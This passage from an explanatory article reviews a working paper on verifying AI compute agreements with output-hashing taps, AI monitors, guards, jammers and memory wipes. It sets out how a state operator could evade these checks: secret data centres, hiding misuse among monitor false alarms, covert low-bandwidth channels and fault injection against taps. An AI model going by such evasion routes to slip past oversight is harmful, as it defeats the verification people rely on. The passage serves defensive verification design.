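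Another commenter pointed out that the system fails if a state can build data centres that the verifier does not know about, so it needs a trusted way to track chips. An operator who wanted to run N could run it in a secret building with no taps. Cankaya agreed with the commenter and called the problem very important, but left it out of scope as more political than technical.

The least settled objection, raised by two commenters, is that a prover could escape blame by hiding among the false alarms. One added that frequent alarms would teach the verifier to dismiss them. Both were referring to the AI programs that would read samples of a model's output and judge whether someone had used it for a forbidden purpose. The working paper proposes that both sides test the system to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations,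 but it does not specify them. The problem is milder for a rule that permits only M, because comparing a rerun with the recorded answer requires no judgement about anyone's purpose, though someone still has to decide whether a mismatch came from N or from a broken machine.

### What still depends on guards and inspectors

The taps are useful only if the operator cannot get data past them. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, the equipment they touch, the cables to the taps, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts and seals. Jammers and filters would limit secret transmissions by radio or power line, ideally to less than a few kilobits per second.

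That limit would stop an operator from smuggling out a large model. At one kilobit per second, the 397 gigabytes of Qwen 3.5's weights would take about 100 years to send. But the same channel could carry around 4,500 answers of 600 tokens each in a day, so an operator who had got N onto the servers could still use it on a modest scale without the answers passing through a tap.

A memory wipe could help find N. The verifier has the prover fill a machine's memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a time limit. If N's weights are taking up space, some of the random data will be missing. Amodo Design, a company that is developing such checks, estimates in *Memory Wipes* that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 machines would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow to write to, or about 43 minutes if the disks were skipped. Done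 once a month, the full wipe would take up about 3% of the machine's working time and the shorter one about 0.1%, but the shorter one would miss a copy of N stored on the disks.

Glitching remains a threat, but the target becomes the tap instead of the AI chip. If an owner could make a tap hash M's answers while N's went out over the link, every later check would pass. Cankaya wants taps to have fixed circuits and no software, ideally with several devices from different suppliers checking one another's hashes, but leaves open how to install them securely and power them. Cankaya also asks readers what would make such hardware secure against fault injection. Guarding one tap for every few hundred AI chips is still easier than guarding every chip, and the verifier can build the tap. But the tap would be in the prover's building and would have to withstand attacks by anyone the guards failed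 to stop.
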